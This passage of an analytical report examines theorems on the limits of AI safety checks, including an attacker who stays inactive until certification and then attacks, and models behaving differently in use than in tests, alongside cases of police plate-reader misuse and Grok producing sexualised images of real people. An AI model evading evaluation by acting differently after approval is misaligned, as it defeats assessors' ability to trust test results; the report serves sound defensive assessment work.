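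Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant exchanges above a given complexity. This does not follow, and it is false for some policies. If every answer must begin with "Dear customer", a few lines of code can confirm compliance for any exchange, however complex. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output, which may be useful whether or not the general claim is true.

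An earlier paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), proves a stronger result on filters. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, so it cannot simply refuse everything.

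The model in the proof was constructed for the purpose, and the paper acknowledges that its behaviour may be contrived. An assessor therefore can't certify a fast prompt filter as sufficient for every possible model, but the filter might still work well for the model a company sells. The main theorem does not cover filters as powerful as the model, or restrictions on what a model can do, such as denying an assistant the ability to send email.

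*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If this software leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also leave unchanged any prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Under further conditions, some prompts beyond the boundary also remain unsafe after rewriting. The result does not apply to systems that may reject a prompt, and "arbitrarily close" is an idealisation for text, where the smallest possible change is one character.

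Both results include the condition that a defence must remain useful, which Vassilev's proof lacks. Assessors should therefore measure both how many attacks a filter stops and how many ordinary requests it refuses.

### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

In a news article of 9 June 2026, NIST presented Vassilev's theorem as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. It recommends that companies employ red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and update the guardrails whenever they find a new attack. It also recommends that companies limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford.

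This is good advice, but the theorem is a poor argument for it. If logic guaranteed a hole in every finite set of guardrails, the updated set would have one too. Vassilev says much the same about Gödel's theorem, where adding statements means "you're back to where you started". A better argument is that updates can make successful attacks rarer and more expensive. The measured attack rates on recent models show that developers can improve resistance considerably, and NIST notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

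Before release, an assessor can test whether the damage from a successful attack stays limited, and a provider that skipped this test could not use Vassilev's theorem as an excuse.

### Why some safe programs cannot be cleared

AI agents often write and run programs, so a company might use a gatekeeper, software that decides whether each program may run. Suppose the rule is that no program may delete the customer database.

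*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) requires the gatekeeper to back every approval with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper can then confirm every violation of a rule, but not every case of compliance. For example, if the rule forbids deleting a database and a program deletes it at step 5,000, a record of the steps so far proves the violation, but a record of 5,000 steps without a deletion does not rule one out at step 5,001.

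The gatekeeper can also read the code, which is often enough to tell whether a program is safe. For example, a program with no means of deleting anything is safe. But reading the code cannot settle every case, because of the halting problem.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could always do this. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G itself, then runs forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will run forever. D would be wrong about G, so no such D can exist.

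Pérez-Acle, following earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, connects this problem to the gatekeeper's:

1. Take any program M. Write a new program that first runs M in isolation and deletes the database only if M stops.
2. The new program obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever.
3. Suppose a rulebook contained checkable evidence for every program that obeys the rule. To find out whether M stops, one could run M and search for evidence that the new program is safe at the same time. One of the two would eventually succeed.
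4. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Some safe programs therefore have no such evidence.

A longer rulebook does not remove the problem. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for a proof of its own approval under the rulebook and deletes the database if it finds one. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook never approves it and the program never deletes anything.

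Such programs can look ordinary. For example, a program could check every even number from 4 upwards and delete the database if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. It passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

For some other rules, the gatekeeper can't even confirm every violation. If a program must eventually answer every customer, an hour's wait doesn't prove a violation, because the answer may still come in the next minute.

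### Time limits and lists of permitted programs

In practice, companies usually limit how long a program may run. The gatekeeper can then run the program in a sandbox until it reaches the limit and see whether it tries to delete anything. The time limit makes every program checkable, although the check may be slow.

No faster check can always be right. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, so a gatekeeper that returns its verdict well before the limit is wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program written to defeat it. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit was right, and the other seven were wrong every time.

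Limiting a program's memory does not make the problem manageable either. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ different states. In the worst case, an always-correct check of whether it ever breaks the rule takes roughly that many steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

But a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. If a company needs its assistant to produce monthly sales reports, the gatekeeper could admit only programs that read the sales table and contain no command for changing data. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system similarly admits only extensions it can prove safe. An assessor can examine such a list before release without predicting which programs the assistant will write.

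The gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs. In simulations of tiny systems, a simple list admitted 71.9% of the harmless programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better list would admit more, so these figures don't measure how many rejections are unavoidable.

Pérez-Acle also tested how often ordinary programs cause difficulty, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. At that longest length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe programs and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

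This is encouraging for accidents, though the programs an AI agent writes are not random sequences of instructions. A longer test is less useful against someone who knows its length, because a deliberately harmful program could wait until the test was over, as Fiat's diesel software did.

Longer tests also failed to remove one kind of error. Another rule required a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it received. Tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that obeyed this rule. The wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other at any cut-off.

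Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require visible actions where possible. A finite record can prove that a program published a signed statement before it first acted, but not that the program will never take a forbidden action. To enforce a prohibition, a company can block the forbidden action while the program runs.

### An attacker who waits for approval

Volkswagen's software kept a car's exhaust clean until the test was over. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much harm an attacker can do with the same strategy against an AI system.

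In Singh's model, an evaluator watches a series of trials, records whether each one ends in failure, and issues a certificate once the results are good enough. The attacker can interfere with the system, for example by changing what it reads. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The attacker can see when the evaluator issues the certificate.
- The evaluator cannot revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the later uses.
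- The attacker still has access after certification.
- When the attacker does nothing, everything the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would without an attacker.

The attacker leaves the system alone until the certificate arrives and then attacks every use. Compared with the same system without an attacker, the expected number of extra failures is at least

*H(v − p)(1 − γ)*

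H is the number of uses that the certificate permits without inspection. A use fails with probability v if the attacker interferes and p if nobody does. γ is the highest acceptable probability that the evaluator refuses to certify a system nobody is attacking.

Suppose a bank gets a certificate for an assistant that will handle 1,000 payments. The assistant makes a serious mistake in 2% of payments normally and 30% under attack, and the evaluator must certify an unattacked system at least 95% of the time. Then H = 1,000, v = 0.30, p = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, which gives

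*1,000 × (0.30 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.05) = 266*

If the bank gets the certificate, it can expect 300 failures instead of 20, or 280 extra. Multiplying by the 95% chance of certification gives 266 extra failures on average.

In the proof, the attacker does nothing until the certificate arrives, so the evaluator sees the same kind of evidence and is equally likely to certify the system with or without an attacker. Each later use adds v − p expected failures. The result shows that an attacker who meets the conditions can do this much damage, not that every attacker will.

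### What a stricter test can and cannot change

Requiring thousands of successful trials instead of 40 would give an evaluator a much better estimate of how often the system fails under normal conditions, but it would not reveal an attacker who is inactive during the trials. In one of Singh's examples, distinguishing a failure rate of 45% from one of 46% takes about 22,942 trials on average. If the system still has a 95% chance of being certified after that many trials, the number of extra failures stays the same.

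The formula shows which other changes would help the bank:

| Change | Expected extra failures |
|---|---|
| None | 266 |
| A longer test with the same chance of certification | 266 |
| The evaluator certifies only half of unattacked systems | 140 |
| The certificate covers only 100 payments | 26.6 |
| Restrictions reduce the failure rate under attack to 5% | 28.5 |

Rejecting half of all sound systems sacrifices a lot to reduce harm, and rejecting all of them would resemble the filter that refuses every prompt. Limiting a certificate to 100 payments reduces the harm per certificate, but if the bank renews it ten times on the same kind of evidence, the attacker can wait each time and the total harm returns to 266.

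Limiting what the assistant can do is more promising. The bank could have ordinary software block any payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. An assessor can check this restriction before release, even if the attacker has not yet done anything. Singh's theorem therefore does not show that checking before release is useless against a patient attacker.

It also allows for tests in which the assessor plays the attacker. An assessor who gives the bank's assistant only ordinary payments will see it fail 2% of the time, however many trials they run. One who also hides hostile instructions in the messages may discover the 30% failure rate and refuse the certificate. The system would then no longer have a 95% chance of certification, so the figure of 266 would not apply. The theorem is most worrying for attacks that an assessor cannot reproduce, perhaps because nobody has invented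 them yet.

The theorem's condition that nobody inspects later uses is also partly a choice. The AI Act requires monitoring after release and lets authorities intervene against a certified system, and Singh proposes a monitor that can permanently revoke approval. But if a provider does not look at the relevant records, or the authority never receives a complaint, the theorem may still apply to the system in practice.

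### Two experiments with simulated systems

In Singh's first experiment, cooperating robots in a simulation were certified and then received commands that would bring them too close together in 34 of 36 episodes (94%), compared with a reference rate of 22.5%. The experiment measured the distance in the commands, not whether the robots collided.

The second experiment used simulated banking tasks and allowed a fairer comparison. All 48 assessments ended with a certificate. Starting from where each assessment ended, Singh ran four more tasks with the attacker active and four with the attacker inactive. The active attacker caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks. With the attacker inactive, 191 tasks had no violations and one timed out.

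Counting the timeout as a violation gives 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. The formula gives two, since the violation rate rises from 0% to 50% over four tasks. The 50% comes from the same experiment, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a current model.

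A further experiment suggests that an attacker may not need to see the certificate. A language model that controlled the attacks received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment had ended. Its estimates of the probability that the assessment had ended averaged 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. The effect of the hints on the number of violations is less certain, because the estimated increase was no longer statistically clear when Singh made pessimistic assumptions about missing results.

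A system can also behave differently after approval without an outside attacker. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model whose behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in tests but common in use. If one test input in 10,000 has the feature, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Examining the model's internal workings might reveal what more random tests would miss.

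### Why none of the proofs covers a user's purpose

For prompt manipulation, the theorem by Ball and colleagues is more relevant than Vassilev's, because it concerns harm and requires the filter to remain useful. Singh's theorem applies most directly to changes after approval. It also covers some prompt attacks, because an attacker who first hears of a product after its release has no effect on the test, just like one who deliberately waited. Pérez-Acle's theorem matters for agents that write and run code. None of these theorems applies to a benefits clerk who uses authorised access to look up a neighbour's income out of curiosity.

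Vassilev's checker examines the text of a prompt, and the clerk types the same text as a colleague who has a proper reason for the search. Pérez-Acle's general theorem applies only to rules that give the same verdict on any two programs with the same visible behaviour. Such a rule must give the same verdict on the clerk's search and the colleague's.

In Singh's model, the evaluator records whether each use ends in failure. The clerk's search returns the correct income, so an accuracy test would count it as a success. If the clerk made 1,000 improper searches, v would equal p, and the formula would give zero extra failures.

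An office could add information about purpose by requiring a case number for every search. Software could then reject a search if the neighbour had no open claim. If the neighbour had one, the clerk could enter its number, and a supervisor would have to find out whether the clerk was working on that case.

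## Police search systems: improper searches by authorised officers

Like the benefits clerk who looks up a neighbour, many American police employees have searched official databases for private reasons. In 2016 the Associated Press (AP) counted officers and other staff whose employers had disciplined them for such searches of police and driver databases. No agency tracked these cases, so the reporters requested records from all 50 states and about three dozen large cities, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

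ABA Journal's *How often do cops access databases for wrong purpose?* reports an AP count of discipline for database misuse from 2013 to 2015. More than 325 people resigned or were fired or suspended, and another 250 received a reprimand, counselling or other lesser discipline. The Cato Institute adds more than 90 instances in which the type of discipline was unspecified. One Michigan officer had looked up the home addresses of women he found attractive. The AP called its total "unquestionably an undercount". Because it counted punishments, it would have included no cases from a department that never checked its officers' searches.

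### Licence-plate readers

An officer can get someone's home address from a driver database and use licence-plate readers to find out where their car was this morning. Flock, the best-known American supplier of these readers, has more than 120,000 cameras, whose image recognition software records 20 billion plate scans a month. An officer types in a plate number and sees where the cameras have recorded the car, and Flock doesn't require a warrant for the search.

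*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, used police and court records to identify at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of, or charged with, misusing licence plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. By late September the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, lists 279 incidents, but these include camera errors and unproven allegations.

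Nobody knows how often officers misuse Flock. The company told a US senator that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). One of its investors called the 40 or so cases known in August "an infinitesimally small number", and they are few relative to Flock's roughly 140,000 active users. But the known cases may understate the misuse. Indianapolis suspended one officer, then audited its whole system, and prosecutors eventually charged five.

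### How the searches came to light

Victims were often the first to notice improper searches. In Georgia, a police chief kept texting his ex-girlfriend about where she had been, and eventually told her that he had used a Flock camera. She later checked Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released as public records, and found that he had looked up her car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Police arrested him for stalking, but he died before trial.

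The same website exposed a Milwaukee officer who allegedly tracked his romantic partner and one of her exes nearly 180 times in two months, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In Katy, Texas, police investigated after an officer's ex-wife complained that he somehow knew where she was (FOX 26's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*).

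An officer in Orange City, Florida, was looking up his girlfriend's car when a colleague noticed and told him to stop. The department audited his searches only after his girlfriend reported him, according to the Miami Herald. He told a detective that he had searched for her plate ten times, for safety reasons, but the log recorded 69 searches, plus 24 for her mother's plate.

In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters spotted odd patterns in audit data, and police arrested a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In Indianapolis, the Post found that one officer had apparently searched for the cars of his wife and two acquaintances 3,759 times in ten months.

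Some departments found misuse themselves. An internal audit in Mooresville, North Carolina, found that one officer had made 31 searches for personal reasons, according to FOX LA's *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026).

Most of these officers searched dozens or hundreds of times, and several told their victims what they had seen. An officer who looks up an ex once and tells no one is much harder to catch, so the known cases probably overrepresent obsessive and careless offenders.

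Police have misused facial recognition too. In 2024 an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after an audit found that the officer had made personal searches on Clearview AI, which compares a face with photos collected from the internet. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received live face-match alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although a city ordinance allowed face searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes. The New Orleans case involved the department's own practice rather than one officer's private use.

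### Why a test of the system finds nothing wrong

As with the benefits clerk, neither an accuracy test nor a security test would flag an officer who looks up his ex-wife's car, and higher accuracy would only make it easier for him to stalk her. The lawfulness of the search depends on whether someone has reported the car stolen, who is investigating the theft and why the officer is looking, and the camera network contains none of these facts.

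Investigators can struggle to establish afterwards why an officer ran a search. An Idaho sheriff searched a plate reader system for his wife's car several times a day and said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that his office could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, partly because Idaho has no separate offence of misusing plate readers.

But an assessor could easily have foreseen this kind of misuse. The AP published its count in 2016, a year before Flock installed its first camera. Flock did not let departments require a case number for every search until July 2025. It announced in August 2026 that it would make this compulsory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project said there was "no reason the system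 shouldn't have been designed that way to begin with". A competent check before release could have recommended making case numbers compulsory.

### Empty reasons and real case numbers

Flock required officers to give a reason for each search, but for years they could type anything. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) describes a search of data from 82,413 cameras in which the officer gave the reason "idk" ("I don't know"). Collins (2026) took the title of an article, *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone’*, from another officer's entry.

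In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case. An assessor could have discovered in a minute that the reason field accepts any text by typing nonsense into it.

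Flock has since replaced the text field with a menu. *Disproportionate by Default*, an article by van Pelt on the Have I Been Flocked site, dates the change to January 2026. A menu stops officers from typing nonsense, but it can make a false reason seem more credible. A Wisconsin officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic had labelled his searches "welfare" checks. Police in Harris County, Texas, now select "Welfare Check" from the menu for legitimate searches. A supervisor who would probably question "la la la la" has no obvious reason to question a false entry of "Welfare Check".

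A case number gives the supervisor something specific to verify. But in Alexandria, Virginia, the local newspaper found at least 56 apparent violations of department policy, most of them searches without a case number or adequate explanation. Flock's new case-number requirement is due by the end of 2026, and officers can bypass it in emergencies. Officers can also misuse a real case number, as the Evansville officer did to disguise personal searches.

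When an officer enters a case number, the software can look up the case in the department's records, confirm that it is open and that the officer is assigned to it, and later report any searched plate that never appears in the file. An assessor can test these checks before release with invented cases. An officer could still attach an ex-wife's plate to a burglary he is investigating, but he would have to put a specific lie on record. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union thinks a required case number would deter false reasons and help expose them, at least in a department "well-managed enough to care".

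### A second approver

A system could also require a second person to approve each search. An assessor can verify that the system blocks searches without approval or, if it lets emergency searches run first, that it reports any that nobody approves afterwards. The published cases contain little direct evidence on how well this works, but they show that the choice of approver matters.

Friends and subordinates are a weak safeguard against improper searches. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and deputy chief resigned over allegations that they had used Flock to track the chief's ex-wife. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective was assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of Flock, and a separate investigation found that the detective had misused it too.

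EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) argues that police should need a judge's warrant to search past licence plate data for a specific vehicle. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises departments and technology vendors, objects that officers often need the information quickly. Urgency is a good reason to allow approval after the fact in emergencies, but a poor reason to let an officer search for an ex-wife hundreds of times over a year without a warrant.

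### Logs and alerts

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that the company's logs allowed investigators to catch officers. He is largely right, since the logs contradicted the officer in Orange City and made it possible to prove how many searches had been run. But a log identifies the account used, which may not belong to the person searching. One of the charged Indianapolis officers, who had searched for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times, told investigators that he had used the login of a colleague who had signed in on his laptop during training.

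An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended. These are ordinary access-control faults, which a competent assessor could find by checking whether the system ends unattended sessions and whether a suspension in the personnel records closes the officer's account.

The Institute for Justice says the volume of searches makes it impossible to check whether the vague reasons officers give are true. Norfolk's 230,000 searches over two years amount to about 315 a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than five hours a day, and a minute is not long enough to trace a search to a case file.

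A random sample would be much cheaper. If a reviewer examines 1% of searches, or about three a day, the chance of picking at least one of an officer's *n* improper searches is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

If a reviewer checks a random 1% of searches, the chance of checking at least one of the Georgia chief's 600 or so searches is 99.8%. The chance is 27% for the 31 searches in Mooresville and 1% for a single search. Even light auditing should therefore expose the worst offenders fairly quickly, although the reviewer still has to recognise a search as improper, which is much easier if it includes a case number. Indianapolis had no regular audits until recently, and only 13 states require departments to audit officers' use of plate readers.

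Alerts can help reviewers find suspicious patterns. In April 2026 Flock introduced a feature that flags patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches at night. The police department in Albany, Georgia, dismissed five officers after the feature flagged possible misconduct there. The feature was optional at first, and about a third of departments used it by August, when Flock announced that it would apply to all searches.

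The Albany case shows that the alerts can work, but Flock has not disclosed its criteria, saying that disclosure would help officers avoid detection. An assessor could review the criteria in confidence and run the alerts on the search logs of known stalkers mixed with logs of ordinary police work, then count the missed stalkers and false alarms. Isaacs advises against replacing human audits with the feature until there is evidence that it does what Flock says.

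The alerts also have to reach someone independent. In some towns the police chief administers the Flock account and would receive alerts about his own searches.

Ryan Mears, the prosecutor in Indianapolis, said that many of the proposed safeguards would not have prevented the conduct there. He may be right about the first improper search, but an alert in the first week could have stopped an officer who averaged 12 searches a day for ten months.

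Public logs helped the victims in Georgia and Milwaukee, but they also give police a reason to record less detail. A police intelligence centre in the Houston area told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about why they used Flock, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The centre was worried about sensitive information leaking through public records requests. One solution is to record a detailed reason for each search, which an independent auditor can read, and publish a shorter version.

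### What the AI Act would cover

These cases happened in the United States, where the EU AI Act does not govern police searches. In the EU, the Act's rules for the same systems would depend mainly on whether they use biometric identification.

| System | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Database that only retrieves criminal or driver records | Not an AI system |
| Plate reader that finds a car by its plate or appearance | AI system, but not high-risk on that basis alone |
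| Software that analyses drivers' movements to profile suspects | Probably high-risk, under the rules on police profiling |
| Face search in stored photos or footage | High-risk |
| Live face matching in public places | Prohibited for police, with exceptions; high-risk where allowed |

A plate number identifies a car, so it is not biometric data even if it leads police to the driver. An ordinary plate reader would therefore need no conformity assessment under the Act, although officers used plate readers in most of the stalking described here.

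The rules are strictest for live face matching. Since February 2025 police may use it in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Under these rules, the alerts in New Orleans would have needed approval, and a general watch for wanted people would be unlikely to qualify.

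Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded material. When police look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request approval from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, police must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The rule follows the timetable for other Annex III uses, so older police systems may have until August 2030.

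Police don't need this approval to initially identify a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This lets them quickly identify a robber from a shop's camera footage. But an officer who photographs a stranger in a bar and wants her name could present her as an unidentified suspect. The search would be illegal, but the face recognition software could not distinguish it from a legal one.

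The EU AI Act's two-person rule, which requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, would not help much. If an officer used a photo to search for an ex-wife, both people could correctly confirm the match even though the search was improper. The rule also does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for police work.

The AI Act's minimum log for these systems does not expressly include the reason for the search or the officer who started it. The EU's 2016 directive on police data fills much of this gap by requiring logs that make it possible to establish the justification for each search and, as far as possible, who made it. The directive also covers plate readers, so a European police force whose reader accepts "idk" as a reason would probably breach it, even though the AI Act would not require anyone to assess the reader before the force bought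 it.

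## Grok and Claude: misuse by ordinary account holders

The officers who misused plate readers had employers that could audit their searches, though many didn't. Someone who signs up for a chatbot at home has no supervisor, so the company running the service is often the only one that can see what they ask the chatbot to do.

In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, openly asked for sexualised images of real people and received them. A few months earlier, spies had used Anthropic's Claude Code while claiming to do legitimate security work. A check before release could have done much more about the first case than the second.

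### Sexualised images on X

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network. Users can ask it to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or pose them sexually. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

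The misuse had probably started before Musk's post. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, and 81% of these images showed people who appeared to be women.

Two organisations estimated the total. The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the 4.4 million images, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

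The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and from this estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two estimates are compatible, because the centre also counted men and children.

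The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so the true total could be below 23,000. The centre's definition of "sexualised" also included people in swimwear or underwear, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the finding when it describes it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

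Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the centre also did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits. In a smaller study, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three quarters of them asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian. Users also coached one another on how to word their requests.

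### X's restrictions and the investigations

On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later it announced that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X also said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal.

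Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented.

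Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later, it called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, began a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

In October, Ofcom announced that it was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. By then the investigation had produced one definite change. Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company fixed this.

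The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. As of 3 December 2026 it had not announced an outcome. Authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations, but in mid-January Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described US government intervention as limited.

### A test that would have taken an afternoon

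A competent tester could have found this problem before release by asking Grok to undress volunteers in photos they had provided of themselves. Even if Grok had complied with only one request in ten, 50 independent requests would have had a 99.5% chance of exposing the fault. Simple text prompts were enough, so the tester would not have needed an ingenious jailbreak.

The misuse was also easy to foresee. One forum for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023. Anyone releasing a free photo editor to millions of people could have expected some of them to try the same thing.

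The case therefore counts against the strong form of the argument, that no prior check can cover misuse by authorised users. The law did require some prior checks. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessment before a significant change, and SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) lists this among the points Ofcom is examining. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year, and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

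Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA assessed Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". X had in effect set the scope of its own assessment, as a vendor does in a Common Criteria security target, and had left out Grok, which later caused the trouble. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services. Such a rule would be easy to enforce, because a regulator can see from the report whether a service is missing.

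Pre-deployment testing would help less if a provider didn't want to find the problem. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. xAI did not respond to the New York Times's questions in January. If Vergnolle is even partly right, a self-assessment would have achieved little, and the test would have required an outsider with the power to delay the release.

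Even a good test would not have settled whether the person in a photo had agreed to the edit, because the photo does not show this. A provider can avoid the question by refusing to undress anyone who looks real. This also turns away adults who want such a picture of themselves, but that seems a minor drawback for a service that posts its results publicly.

### Why Grok needed no conformity assessment

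A chatbot that writes, answers questions and edits photos for the general public is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, however much harm its users can do with it. Grok would therefore have needed no conformity assessment even if the high-risk rules had already applied. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to get a certificate before release.

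The EU banned the harmful product instead of adding image generators to the high-risk list. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act contained no such ban. The Council added one to its negotiating position in March 2026 and the Parliament did so in parallel, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They reached a provisional deal in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

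### What the prohibition covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows someone to make it, for example in a criminal investigation.

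A provider may not put such a system on the market or into service in either of two cases:

1. Producing this material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

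The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

The second case is the relevant one for a general-purpose service like Grok. Nobody has to approve the service before release, but a provider that has never tested its safeguards will struggle to defend them afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. They must also allow for foreseeable ways round them, including many jailbreaks. If users find an unforeseen way round them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures.

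Many of the bikini pictures on X would fall outside the ban on intimate images, however humiliating they were for the women shown. The preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area and anus, and to exposed buttocks and female breasts. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexually explicit activity. The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million don't show how many images the ban would cover.

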